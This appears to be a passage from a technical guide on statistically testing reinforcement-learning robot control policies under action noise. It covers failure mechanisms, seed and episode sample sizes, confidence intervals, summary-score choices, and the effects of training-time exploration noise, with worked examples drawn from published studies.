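To test for this mechanism, the tester estimates the failure rate at each σ by dividing the number of failures by the total number of steps the robots completed before failure or the horizon. The logarithm of the rate, plotted against 1/σ², should be roughly a straight line. At a fixed σ, the logarithm of the share of surviving episodes should also fall linearly with the number of steps, because the chance of failure per step is constant. If most failures happen in the first few steps, the starting states are a more likely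 cause.

Researchers who study walking machines already think this way. *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (2020) simulates walkers on ground whose slope changes randomly at every step. With any nonzero Gaussian roughness, the probability of a fall approaches 1 over time. The study therefore compares walkers by *mean first passage time*, the average number of steps before a fall, which Byl and Tedrake introduced for walking in 2009. A walker that usually walks for a long time but eventually falls is called *metastable*.

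*Stochastic stability analysis of legged locomotion using unscented transformation* (2022) calculates the mean first passage time, the average number of steps before a fall, without waiting for falls. It divides the robot's possible states into a finite set and builds a matrix of the probabilities of moving between them in one step. One state represents a fallen robot, which cannot get back up. The second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix, λ₂, is the chance of staying up for one more step once the starting state no longer matters. The mean first passage time is 1/(1 − λ₂), so a λ₂ of 0.999 gives 1,000 steps. This method is useful for very reliable policies, since a simulation might have to run for days to produce enough falls to count.

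The exponential formula assumes Gaussian noise. Real disturbances may include occasional large jerks, and a single jerk can then push the system out of its stable region. *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search* (2021) is about noise in the learning process, but it states a general result that when a system has several sources of such *heavy-tailed* noise, the source with the heaviest tail determines both the time and the direction of the exit. On a robot with eight motors, one gearbox that sometimes slips could therefore cause nearly all the falls, and a sweep with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation would greatly underestimate how often they happen.

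### Exhausted control authority

A policy can correct only as fast as its actuators permit. Suppose the device can move at most 0.1 per step. With k = 0.5, the policy reaches this limit when the error exceeds 0.2. At σ = 0.03 this practically never happens, and the spread is the usual 1.15σ. When σ is well above the limit, the policy pushes towards zero at full strength nearly all the time, and the settled standard deviation approaches

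σ²/(√2 u_max)

where u_max is the largest permitted command. At σ = 0.3 this gives 0.64, compared with 0.35 for the same policy without a limit. The variance now grows as σ⁴, as it did for the return in the earlier example, but this time the feedback really is weaker.

The device always returns eventually because it doesn't move away from zero by itself. A balancing pole does, so the consequences are worse. If an uncontrolled error grows by 10 per cent per step, the loop is

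x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) + σε(t)

With u_max = 0.1, an error of 1 grows to 1.1, and the strongest correction brings it back only to 1. A larger error keeps growing despite full correction. In general, if an uncontrolled error grows by a factor a per step, the recoverable region ends at u_max/(a − 1). The action limits thus set the edge in the exit-time calculation, and the failures look like the rare escapes described above.

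The tester can use the log to check whether the limits are responsible, by comparing the share of commands at the limit in the last second before a failure with the share in ordinary operation. A stronger test, possible in a simulator, is to raise the limit and run the same noise again. In the linear example, doubling u_max doubles the σ at which failures reach any given rate. But many learned policies scale their output to the action limits, so raising the limit also raises the policy's gain. For those policies, the tester has to keep the original command scaling or rely on the log.

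*SafeExplorer* attributes a collapse at high noise to this cause. In this method, a recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region and steers it back towards standing. A separate policy was trained at each noise level. The ± figures are standard deviations over training seeds, so they don't measure spread across episodes.

| σ | Reward | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
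| 0 | 4609 ± 1062 | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4212 ± 587 | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2813 ± 981 | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1863 ± 542 | 1659 ± 1807 |

The paper's table ends at 0.10. The text gives the results for 0.20 and explains that the table omits them as a known failure outside the method's working range, since noise at that level is about as large as the recovery controller's actions.

The spread in falls doesn't jump relative to the average between 0.10 and 0.20. The standard deviation grows more than fivefold, which looks like a threshold, but the mean also more than quadruples. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 1.3, 1.5, 0.8 and 1.1 at the four levels. Falls are still probably distributed very unevenly across seeds, since the bound applied to PPO's errors implies that at least one seed had about 3,400 falls, twice the average.

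The reward doesn't collapse at 0.20 either. It loses 1,399 points between 0.05 and 0.10, but only 950 between 0.10 and 0.20, an interval twice as wide. Its spread at 0.20 is half its spread without noise. Only the falls support the word "collapse", and the published table doesn't show them.

Weak recovery is a plausible reason for the extra falls, but the experiment can't confirm it because the noise affected both the main policy and the recovery controller. Adding noise to one at a time would separate the effects. It would also have been better to keep the last row in the table and label it a stress test, because no measurement of actuator error showed that 0.20 was outside the realistic range.

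### Noise proportional to the command

Some actuators make errors that grow with the command, such as a motor that delivers between 90 and 110 per cent of the requested movement. In the linear loop, σ then becomes a fraction of the command:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)(1 + σε(t)) = (1 − k − kσε(t))x(t)

Squaring and averaging shows that the mean squared error changes at every step by the factor

(1 − k)² + k²σ²

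If this exceeds 1, the variance grows without limit. For k = 0.5, it reaches 1 at σ = √3, or about 1.73. With added constant noise of standard deviation s, the settled spread is 1.15s at σ = 0, 1.41s at σ = 1, 2.31s at σ = 1.5 and 6.0s at σ = 1.7. Unlike the bends in the earlier examples, this one marks a definite noise level at which the settled variance becomes infinite, and changing the axes does not remove it.

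Most runs can still converge when σ is above the threshold. A typical run converges if the average logarithm of the factor |1 − k − kσε| is negative, which for k = 0.5 holds up to σ of about 3.6. With the same k, σ = 2 and no constant noise, the mean squared error grows by 25 per cent per step and is 70,000 times its initial value after 50 steps, while the error of a typical run shrinks by about 40 per cent per step. Almost all of the mean squared error comes from extremely rare runs with enormous errors.

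A batch of 100 episodes will almost certainly contain none of these runs, so its measured variance will be tiny. Larger batches tend to give larger values, which is a warning sign. In a loop that also has constant noise, comparing the median with the RMS error often reveals this behaviour. The tester can also plot the reciprocal of the variance against σ². For a linear loop with both kinds of noise, the points lie on a straight line that reaches zero at the threshold, so the tester can estimate the threshold from measurements well below it.

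The threshold rarely matters for a reasonable motor with a moderate policy. For k = 0.5, an error of 10 per cent of the command raises the variance by only 0.3 per cent. The threshold is σ = √((2 − k)/k), so it is much lower for an aggressive policy, at 0.58 for k = 1.5 and 0.23 for k = 1.9. A standard sweep adds noise of fixed size, which can't produce this divergence, so the tester should check that the size of the executed noise depends on the size of the command before considering this explanation.

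### Sensitive dynamics

In some closed loops, tiny differences grow large even without noise. The *Lyapunov exponent* λ measures how fast they grow. If two runs start very close together, the distance between them after t steps is on average e^(λt) times the initial distance. In the linear loop, λ is the logarithm of |α|, which is −0.69 for k = 0.5 and +0.02 for the unstable loop with α = 1.02. A system has one exponent per state component, and the largest determines whether nearby runs separate. If the largest is positive but the sum of all the exponents is negative, the system is *chaotic*, which means that nearby runs separate but stay within a limited region.

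Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for SAC, TD3 and DreamerV3 on seven simulated tasks. TD3 learns two estimates of future reward and uses the lower one, while DreamerV3 trains its policy inside a learned model of the task. They trained three policies for each method and task. They followed perturbations of size 10⁻⁴ for 1,000 steps, rescaled them every ten steps to keep them small, and averaged the results over 20 starting states.

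On the simple tasks (a point mass and two versions of cart-pole), SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, while DreamerV3's were slightly positive. On the harder tasks (three for a two-legged walker and one for a running cheetah), all three methods produced chaotic motion. With no policy acting, the largest exponent was zero, so feedback from the policies created the sensitivity. DreamerV3's exponent for walking was 0.16. At that rate, a perturbation of 10⁻⁴ grows to 1 in 57 steps.

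Young and Pugeault perturbed states and observations, not actions. But noise on an action perturbs the next state, and that perturbation should then grow at a similar rate. Over a 1,000-step episode, even tiny action noise therefore has time to spread the states over the whole region in which the robot moves. If all episodes start from the same state, the spread is zero at σ = 0, jumps at the first nonzero level and hardly grows after that, so the apparent threshold is just the lowest nonzero noise level the tester chose.

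Performance may be unaffected, because a walker can be in a different phase of its stride and still walk well. Young and Pugeault therefore calculated a separate exponent for the rewards. It was negative on the simple tasks, including those where DreamerV3's states were chaotic, and positive for the walker and the cheetah. In one walking example with SAC, altering only the size of one initial perturbation changed the total reward considerably, although the policy did well on average.

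The exponent predicts noise tolerance poorly in their data. They trained DreamerV3 with a penalty on diverging predictions, then added Gaussian noise to the observations. With the penalty, performance under noise improved on four of six tasks. On the standing task, the penalty cut the exponent from 0.169 to 0.065, but performance under noise stayed about the same. On cart-pole swing-up, the exponent rose from 0.015 to 0.024, but performance under noise improved. Each figure is uncertain because there were three training runs per task, but the results don't support ranking policies by exponent.

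Newer results in *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) give another reason for caution. Young and Pugeault retrained existing policies to follow the best trajectory each had produced, and they report roughly a tenfold reduction in the exponent for both SAC and PPO. The published figures support this for SAC, where the exponent for a walking humanoid fell from 0.192 to 0.003. For PPO, however, the exponent fell at most about threefold, and on one walker task it rose.

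The PPO policies for the humanoid already had low exponents, about 0.01, before the retraining, but they scored only 12 to 84 points. SAC scored 937 on the standing task and 920 on the walking task. A humanoid that always falls over behaves predictably, so a policy can have a low exponent and still fail the task. Low sensitivity in a noise sweep is likewise desirable only if the policy does the task.

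The sensitivity also affects how the return depends on the policy. In a theorem that Young and Pugeault summarise, Wang and colleagues show that if future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step and λ is greater than −ln γ, the return is a fractal function of the policy's parameters, with a roughness exponent of −ln γ/λ. For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.16, the exponent is about 0.06, so halving a change in the parameters reduces the guaranteed upper limit on the change in return by only about 4 per cent.

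Rahn and colleagues found such rough landscapes in practice. They took 600 policies for a simulated four-legged robot, from 20 training runs each of PPO, SAC and TD3, applied 1,000 different single learning updates to each policy, and measured the return after every update. Policies with similar average returns differed widely in the spread of their returns, and for some policies up to about 10 per cent of the updates produced unexpectedly poor returns. Rahn and colleagues suggest that policies with less spread may also cope better with other disturbances. This is reasonable, but it is unproven for action noise because white noise changes from step to step, while a changed parameter distorts every action in the run the same way.

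Longer runs make such landscapes rougher, at least without feedback. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* compares movements lasting 1 to 20 seconds. When an optimiser chose a fixed sequence of torques, longer movements produced landscapes with more separate peaks. The landscapes for policies, which react to the state, were much smoother.

The best test for sensitivity is to run two episodes with identical noise draws from starting states that differ by a tiny amount, and plot the distance between them on a logarithmic scale. In the linear loop, the noise cancels out of the difference, which shrinks by the factor α at every step however large σ is. If the two runs converge but ordinary episodes spread widely, the spread comes from the different noise in each episode. If the distance grows along a straight line, the slope is the Lyapunov exponent at that noise level, which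 can differ from the exponent at σ = 0.

### Whether the threshold belongs to the policy

A threshold is a property of the closed loop if it does not change when only the measurement method changes. The noise level at which variance diverges under proportional noise is one such threshold, because it depends on the gain and not on how the test is run. Another is the noise level at which a policy starts to run out of control authority, although this depends on both the policy and the actuator, so a stronger motor would change it.

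When variance follows ordinary scaling with noise, the apparent threshold is an artifact of the plot. In a chaotic loop, the position of the jump at the first nonzero noise level depends on which levels were tested. The tester can check this by adding a level ten times lower. If the jump moves down to the new level, the original σ was not a real threshold.

For escapes, the failure rate at each σ is a property of the closed loop and the noise, but the σ at which failures become noticeable also depends on the horizon and the number of episodes. The tester can report the failure rate, or give the threshold with its horizon and failure probability, such as "10 per cent of episodes fail within 1,000 steps at σ = 0.067". The PPO result can't support such a statement, because it covers a single combination of noise levels and shows only that some runs probably failed there.

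At 50 control steps per second, a failure rate of 0.001 per step means one failure every 20 seconds on average. The device on the table has a 90 per cent chance of lasting an hour only if σ is below 0.052. A sweep with 100-step episodes would give a threshold of 0.080.

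## Sample sizes, summary scores and rankings

The failure rates, thresholds and average scores from a sweep are estimates from a limited number of runs. Their possible error depends on which part of the experiment the tester repeated. Even when the estimates are precise, which of two policies ranks higher can depend on how the tester reduces each curve to one number.

### Three sources of spread

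Scores vary because episodes have different noise draws and may begin in different states, and because each training seed produces a different policy. Running more episodes of one policy averages out the noise draws and starting states, but gives no information about how policies trained with other seeds would score.

Suppose the tester trains S policies with the same algorithm and runs n episodes of each, with new noise and a new starting state every time. If the policies' true average scores have a standard deviation s_p, and the episodes of one policy have a standard deviation s_e, the standard error of the algorithm's average score is

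√(s_p²/S + s_e²/(Sn))

The table uses s_p = 100 and s_e = 200.

| Policies | Episodes of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 108 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 37 |
| 10 | 100 | 32 |
| 20 | 30 | 24 |

We learn less about an algorithm from 1,000 episodes of one policy than from 100 episodes spread over ten policies trained from different seeds. If we only want to know whether one particular policy will work on one robot, the other seeds don't matter, and 1,000 episodes give its average score with a standard error of 6. In both cases, the starting states have to vary.

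With five training runs per group, a test can find a significant difference where none exists. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah, scoring each run by its average over 100 episodes. A t-test that allows for unequal variances gave p = 0.031, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference of 259 to 1,564 points, although the true performance of the two sets was the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) splits ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings into two groups of five, which differ with p = 0.0016. There are 126 ways to make such a split, and about six of them should pass a 5 per cent test by chance, so this example does not show how often such differences occur.

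The number of seeds needed to detect a true difference Δ between two algorithms is roughly

15.7 s_p²/Δ² per algorithm

for a 5 per cent two-sided test that detects the difference 80 per cent of the time, if each policy has enough episodes for the noise to average out. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for models that have already had other training, applies the same calculation to a seed standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

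By the same reasoning, the 397-point drop between σ = 0 and σ = 0.05 in the *SafeExplorer* results could easily be chance, because its standard error is 384 with ten seeds per level. Detecting a drop of this size reliably would take about 74 seeds per level.

A ± figure is useful only if the reader knows which spread it measures. Glossop and colleagues give one for PPO's cart-pole error without disturbances. Repeating one deterministic policy from a single state would give no spread, so the starting states, the sampled actions or the trained policies must have varied in that test.

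### Intervals for means, quantiles and failure rates

To get an interval for an algorithm's mean score, the tester averages the episode scores of each policy and treats the S averages as the sample. The 95 per cent interval is their mean plus or minus t·s/√S, where s is the standard deviation of the averages and t is 4.30 for three seeds, 2.78 for five and 2.09 for twenty. A common mistake is to pool all the episodes as if they were independent. In the example above, with 20 policies and 30 episodes each, pooling would give a standard error of 9 instead of the correct 24.

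A *bootstrap* interval avoids assuming a normal distribution. The tester draws S policies at random from the sample, with replacement, recalculates the score, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results. When a score combines several tasks, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend resampling separately within each task. They checked the method against 200 training runs of one algorithm on Atari games and found that the intervals were too narrow with three runs. They also point out that two algorithms may perform differently even if their intervals overlap, so the tester then needs an interval for the difference.

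Agarwal and colleagues prefer the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. It varies less than the median and isn't dominated by a few extreme scores. In a noise sweep, however, the extreme scores may be the failures the tester is looking for. If four of twenty policies collapse at some noise level, the interquartile mean discards all four, so the tester should report the number of collapsed policies alongside the mean.

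Confidence intervals for quantiles can be calculated from the sorted scores alone. With 25 independent episodes, the range from the 8th to the 18th lowest score has about a 96 per cent chance of containing the true median. Low quantiles need more episodes. The chance that none of 25 scores falls below the true 10th percentile is 0.9²⁵, or 7 per cent, so the lowest score isn't a 95 per cent lower confidence limit for that percentile. Such a limit requires at least 29 episodes for the 10th percentile, 59 for the 5th and 299 for the 1st.

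For failure rates, the most misleading result is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper 95 per cent limit

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. Zero failures in 25 episodes therefore still allows a true failure rate of about 11 per cent. For the 15 successful episodes per condition in the Spot navigation tests, the limit is 18 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent takes 299 episodes without a failure.

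When there are some failures, the textbook formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) works badly for small samples. For three failures in 25 episodes, it gives −1 to 25 per cent, while the *Wilson interval*, which most statistics software offers, gives 4 to 30 per cent. Both intervals describe a single policy. Failures usually cluster in a few bad seeds, so a tester making a claim about an algorithm should use a bootstrap that resamples whole policies.

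Testing for a difference at every noise level also raises the chance of a false positive. With eight noise levels and a 5 per cent test at each, the chance of at least one false positive would be 34 per cent if the tests were independent. It is lower in practice because the same policies are tested at every level. Colas and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Choosing the realistic noise level as the main comparison before running the sweep avoids most of the problem without making the test less sensitive.

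### Testing policies with the same noise

Two policies are easier to compare if they face the same noise. For each episode, the tester generates a starting state and a full sequence of noise draws in advance, gives them to both policies, and analyses the difference in score. The sequences have to be generated separately for each episode, because if the code takes them from one continuous stream, a policy that falls early uses fewer draws, and from then on the two policies face different noise.

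If the two sets of scores have equal spread and correlation r, pairing multiplies the variance of the average difference by 1 − r. At a correlation of 0.9, the tester needs a tenth as many episodes for the same precision.

The linear loop shows when to expect a high correlation. Under the same noise, two policies that leave fractions α and β of the error after each step have settled positions with covariance σ²/(1 − αβ). Detecting the difference in mean squared terminal error between k = 0.5 and k = 0.6 with 80 per cent power takes about 2,460 episodes of each policy with separate noise, but only about 54 with shared noise, because the two devices then move almost identically. Sharing noise saves only 22 per cent of the episodes for k = 0.5 and k = 0.1, because their responses are quite different, but 30 episodes of each are enough to distinguish them anyway.

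Pairing helps less once the trajectories diverge. In a chaotic loop, the same push may soon reach one robot as its foot lands and the other in mid-stride, and affect them differently. With DreamerV3's walking policies, this would happen within a few dozen steps of a 1,000-step episode. The scores are then almost independent, and the tester needs about as many episodes as without pairing. The tester should therefore calculate r from the data instead of assuming that shared noise helped.

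Pairing can also help when comparing failure rates. Suppose one policy fails in 10 of 200 episodes and another in 20. Without pairing, the difference is borderline, at p = 0.06. If both policies failed in eight of the same episodes, the paired test uses only the 14 episodes in which one failed and the other didn't. The better policy failed in two of these and the worse in 12. A split at least this uneven has a probability of about 1 per cent if the policies are equally reliable. If they never failed in the same episode, the split is 10 to 20 and p is 0.10, so pairing gave no advantage.

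Matching the training seeds of two algorithms is much less effective. In a bachelor's thesis on sensor noise, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) paired results by seed number and noise level. But his two algorithms used different networks, and starting both from seed 42 doesn't make their training runs similar.

### Four ways to score a curve

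Suppose policy A scores 100 − 100σ and policy B scores 90 − 50σ at noise level σ, and both curves are known exactly. A scores higher without noise, but B loses less as noise rises, so B scores higher once σ exceeds 0.2.

| Summary score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at σ = 0.1 | 90 | 85 | A |
| Loss from σ = 0 to 0.1 | 10% | 5.6% | B |
| Average from 0 to 0.1 | 95 | 87.5 | A |
| Average from 0 to 0.5 | 75 | 77.5 | B |
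| Largest σ with a score of at least 85 | 0.15 | 0.10 | A |
| Largest σ with a score of at least 70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | B |

The average is the area under the curve divided by the width of the range. A has the higher average if the range ends below 0.4 and B if it ends above, so the ranking depends on the choice of range. An average over noise levels is meaningful if its weights reflect how likely each level is on the hardware. For example, if the measured actuator error lies between 0.08 and 0.12, the tester can average over that interval, where A is ahead throughout.

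The score at the realistic noise level is the most useful summary for choosing a policy to deploy. The largest acceptable σ gives the safety margin, but it can be imprecise when the curve is flat, because the error in σ is the error in the score divided by the slope. An error of 2 points in the score shifts the limit by 0.02 for A and 0.04 for B. As in the earlier examples, the percentage loss favours the policy with the lower score.

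This kind of reversal occurs in Rodić's thesis. He tested PPO, with and without a memory in the network, on a version of cart-pole with two possible actions, using five seeds and 100 episodes at each of six levels of sensor noise. His robustness score was the area under each curve divided by the width of the noise range and by the noise-free return. The version with memory scored highest of his four variants. Yet its return was 229 to 259 points below that of ordinary PPO at σ = 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and ordinary PPO's noise-free return was nearly 500. The memory version did better only at σ = 0.4 and 0.5. Without the division by the noise-free return, ordinary PPO comes out ahead, by about 90 points on average over the six levels.

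Some scores also subtract a penalty for spread. Flageat, Lim and Cully, in *Beyond Expected Return*, define

score = average return − α × MAD

where MAD is the median distance of the returns from their own median, and α (unrelated to the α of the linear loop) is a weight that the user chooses. They tested each policy in 256 episodes, with ten seeds per algorithm and the same noise in training and testing. On Ant with action noise, SAC had an average return of 6,752 and a MAD of 119. R-ES, an evolutionary method that also rewards consistency, had 4,790 and 0.55. SAC leads if α is below about 17, and at the published setting of α = 2,000 its score is −231,613.

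That setting is hard to justify for this pair. Half of SAC's returns lie within about 119 points of the median, less than 2 per cent of its average return, so most of its episodes probably beat a typical R-ES episode by a wide margin. The MAD can also miss the failures that matter most. Flageat and colleagues motivate their score with the example of a robot that cooks an excellent breakfast 85 per cent of the time and burns the eggs otherwise. If the excellent breakfasts all score the same, the median distance from the median is zero, and the robot counts as perfectly consistent. Reporting its failure rate of 15 per cent would reveal the problem.

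### Two action-noise sweeps from 2025

In the clipped action-noise sweep described earlier, You and colleagues tested maximum total correlation (MTC) with 20 seeds per task, a strong design by the field's standards. MTC led on a combined score, which they calculated by dividing each score by the best method's mean score on that task, then averaging over the eight tasks.

You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, ran a similar sweep for TERL, a method that rewards action sequences that are easy to predict from the states. They used six walking, running and standing tasks and six noise levels from 0.05 to 0.30, again with 20 seeds and 30 episodes per seed. They compared TERL with SAC and with two other methods that favour simple behaviour, RPC and LZ-SAC. The noise-free column below and SAC's combined score at σ = 0.30 can be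 calculated from their published scores for each task.

| Method | Combined score, no noise | Combined score, σ = 0.30 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TERL | 1.00 | 0.89 | 90.1% |
| SAC | 0.80 | 0.71 | 89.1% |
| RPC | 0.62 | 0.56 | 90.7% |
| LZ-SAC | 0.54 | 0.37 | 68.4% |

TERL's score is 1.6 times RPC's at σ = 0.30, as You et al. point out, but also without noise, so noise added almost nothing to its relative lead. TERL has the highest absolute score at every noise level, and therefore also wins on area under the curve and on the largest σ at which a policy still meets a required score. Its percentage loss is 0.1 to 0.7 points smaller than RPC's up to σ = 0.25, but larger at σ = 0.30. These percentages have no uncertainty intervals, and without results for each seed we can't tell whether such small gaps are due to chance. The data support the claim that TERL performs best under noise,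 but they don't show that it loses less to noise than RPC or SAC.

The percentages also weight the tasks differently for each method. The two humanoid tasks provide a third of TERL's combined score but only 8 per cent of RPC's, because RPC scores so little on them. Suppose both methods keep 95 per cent of their score on the other four tasks, while on the humanoid tasks TERL keeps 82 per cent and RPC keeps 60. TERL is then at least as robust as RPC on every task, but it keeps 91 per cent overall and RPC keeps 92. To avoid this, the tester can calculate the share kept on each task separately and leave out tasks that a method never learned.

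MTC's head start was smaller. Its combined score, calculated from the published noise-free scores, is 1.00, against 0.90 for SAC and 0.87 for RPC. In their appendix, You and colleagues acknowledge that robustness is hard to compare when policies start from different levels, and they examine Walker Stand, where three methods start almost equal. Without noise, MTC scored 983, RPC 980 and SAC 985. Under strong action noise, MTC kept a higher return than both. With equal starting points, absolute score and percentage loss give the same ranking, so this is the best evidence that MTC makes policies less sensitive to noise. However, it covers only one task, and the clipping may still have favoured some policies over others.

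Their tests on eight robot-arm tasks add weaker support. At an action-noise strength of 2.0, MTC had the highest success rate on seven tasks, but its 90 per cent interval lay entirely above both competitors' intervals on only three. On two tasks no method succeeded in more than 1 per cent of episodes. On a drawer-opening task MTC succeeded in 60 per cent of episodes and RPC in 21 per cent. RPC did about as badly when tested with a heavier arm or sensor noise instead, so it had probably never learned the task well.

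The two papers also don't independently confirm each other. On the four tasks they share, all 16 scores for the competing methods are identical, including the intervals. You et al. probably reused the same training runs, in which case a set of SAC or RPC policies that did poorly by chance would have made both MTC and TERL look better by comparison.

### When performance improves with noise

Some curves rise as noise increases, as in Glossop and colleagues' quadrotor results. WCPG, the worst-case method that improved most, was one of the weaker methods on that task without noise. Its improvement could be due to the early endings discussed above, chance, or an unusually poor noise-free result.

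Their cart-pole results show why chance is a plausible explanation. One table covers nine policies, including PPO and versions of RARL and RAP trained against adversaries of different strengths. With action noise of scale 1, the error fell for four policies, rose for four and stayed the same for one, which is what we would expect if mild noise had no consistent effect. At scale 3 it fell for only three, all of them RARL policies whose noise-free errors were more than twice PPO's. The most striking improvement was from 0.526 to 0.247 at scale 1, but 0.247 is still higher than PPO's noise-free error of 0.215.

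Picking the best point on a curve exaggerates such effects. If the true curve is flat and each point has a standard error of 10, the highest score among seven noisy levels will average about 14 points above the true score. Agarwal and colleagues found the same bias in training results, where reporting the best evaluation instead of the final one changed scores by more than the real difference between algorithms.

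Noise can also bring a real benefit. Suppose the motor in the linear loop ignores any command smaller than 0.05 in magnitude. With k = 0.5, a device at 0.08 receives a command of −0.04 and never moves. If the tester adds noise of σ = 0.02 to the command before it reaches the motor, the total exceeds 0.05 in magnitude in about three steps out of ten, nearly always in the right direction. The first movement leaves the device at about 0.02 on average. Engineers overcome friction in the same way, by adding small vibrations called *dither*. The benefit disappears at higher σ, where the noise moves the device too far.

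To check whether an improvement is real, the tester can choose the promising noise level from one set of runs, then compare it with σ = 0 in new episodes, using the same starting states for both and several training seeds. A real benefit should persist and change smoothly across neighbouring noise levels. The tester should also check that episodes didn't get shorter, and look at what the policy does at σ = 0. If it sits still beside the goal or repeats the same mistake in every episode, the noise is compensating for a fault, and fixing the fault will probably help more than adding noise. Finally, the tester should compare the results with the best noise-free policy available, because a score that rises with noise but stays below that policy's score doesn't justify adding noise.

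## Exploration noise: testing with it on, off or changed in training

Most learning algorithms add noise to a policy's actions during training, so a test result depends on the noise levels in both training and testing. Researchers use "noise robustness" for three different experiments: adding noise to a fixed policy (a noise sweep as defined at the start), switching off the training noise and recording how performance changes, and training a new policy at every noise level.

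### Three results from one task

A one-step task from a proof in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) shows how the three experiments differ. The policy chooses a number x. The reward is 1 at x = 0 and falls by 1 per unit to the left and 0.5 per unit to the right. Without noise, the best choice is 0. Noise can push x to the left of 0, where reward falls faster, so the best choice moves right. For uniform noise with standard deviation σ, it is σ/√3, or 0.17 at σ = 0.3.

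| Policy | Tested without noise | Tested at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without noise, x = 0 | 1.000 | 0.805 |
| Trained at σ = 0.3, x = 0.17 | 0.913 | 0.827 |

In a noise sweep of the first policy, the reward falls by 0.195 from left to right along the top row. This drop measures how sensitive that policy is to noise. When the second policy's training noise is switched off, the reward rises by about 0.09 from right to left along the bottom row. With retraining, the reward falls by 0.173 from the top left to the bottom right, which is how much noise lowers the reward when the policy can adapt to it.

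Training often fails to find the best policy for each noise level, so a retraining curve, such as the one for *SafeExplorer*, partly reflects how well the algorithm learned at each level. If training always found the best policy, the retraining curve could never lie below the curve of a fixed policy.

The type of noise can even determine whether the algorithm learns the task at all. In Mountain-Car, a car has to swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The reward is 100 for reaching the top, minus a penalty for the force used, so a policy that does nothing scores 0. Hollenstein and colleagues first drove the car with noise alone, and Gaussian and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise both gave returns of about −30. But when they trained policies, training succeeded with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise and failed with Gaussian noise. This difference concerns exploration, so we can't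 infer from it how either policy would cope with a noisy motor.

The training noise level may not be a single number either. Hollenstein and colleagues found that reducing the noise as training progressed generally improved the final policy and made results more consistent across training seeds. PPO usually learns its noise level along with the policy, and SAC varies it from state to state. Comparisons of training and test noise therefore need to include the noise level at the end of training as well as the initial setting.

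### How much performance training with noise can cost

Montenegro and colleagues analyse the common practice of training with noise and then deploying the policy without it. For a deterministic policy with parameters θ, the *deterministic objective* J_D(θ) is the expected return without noise, and the *stochastic objective* J_A(θ) is the expected return when zero-mean noise of standard deviation σ is added to each of the d action components at every step. Training maximises J_A, but the deployed policy's expected return is J_D.

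The noise has to be independent from step to step and can't depend on the state. It need not be Gaussian, and its components may be correlated within a step. The analysis also assumes that σ stays fixed during training, so it doesn't cover algorithms that learn σ.

The main assumption is *Lipschitz continuity*, which limits how quickly the return can change with the actions. If the policy's action at step t changes by at most δ in every state, the expected return may change by at most L_t δ. Let L be the sum of these constants over the episode. Then, for every policy,

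|J_D(θ) − J_A(θ)| ≤ Lσ√d

The average length of the noise vector is at most σ√d, by the same calculation as for the error vector earlier. Multiplying this by L_t and summing over the steps gives the bound.

Now let θ_A be the policy with the highest return under noise, and J_D* the highest possible return without noise. The loss from having trained with noise is at most twice as large:

J_D* − J_D(θ_A) ≤ 2Lσ√d

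This holds because the policy that is best without noise loses at most Lσ√d when noise is added. θ_A does at least as well under that noise, and it loses at most another Lσ√d when the noise is removed.

In the one-step task, L is 1 and the loss is 1.000 − 0.913 = 0.087, or 0.29Lσ. Montenegro and colleagues use independent copies of this task, one for each of d components, to prove a lower bound of 0.28Lσ√d. So under their assumption, no general bound on the loss can shrink faster than σ. The task was built to be difficult, and policies on other tasks may lose less.

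The linear loop, for example, loses nothing. Suppose the penalty per step is x² + ru², as in the earlier example. With noise, the average settled penalty is

σ²(1 + rk²)/(1 − (1 − k)²)

Without noise, the total penalty from a starting error x₀ is the same expression with x₀² in place of σ². The noise level multiplies the penalty of every gain by the same factor, so the best gain is the same with and without noise.

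### Where smoothness and continuity matter

The loss in the one-step task is proportional to σ because the reward has a sharp corner at its peak. If the peak were smooth but still asymmetric, small noise would shift the best choice by an amount proportional to σ². The reward lost near a smooth peak grows with the square of that shift, so the loss would be proportional to σ⁴. Halving the noise would then reduce the loss by a factor of 16 instead of 2.

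The two bounds above require only continuity. Montenegro and colleagues use smoothness, meaning that the slopes also change gradually, to calculate how many training episodes are enough. For GPOMDP, a method that estimates the slope of the return from noisy episodes, halving σ makes the estimate noisier and quadruples the bound on the number of episodes. If the environment isn't smooth, only the noise smooths the objective, so halving σ also weakens the smoothing and the bound grows sixteenfold.

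Without continuity, the bound on performance itself fails. Suppose an episode succeeds if the device ends within 0.3 of zero, and a policy brings it to rest at exactly 0.3. The policy always succeeds without noise, but symmetric noise makes it fail half the time, however small σ is. No value of L can account for that jump. A similar jump can occur when a robot places its foot at the edge of a step.

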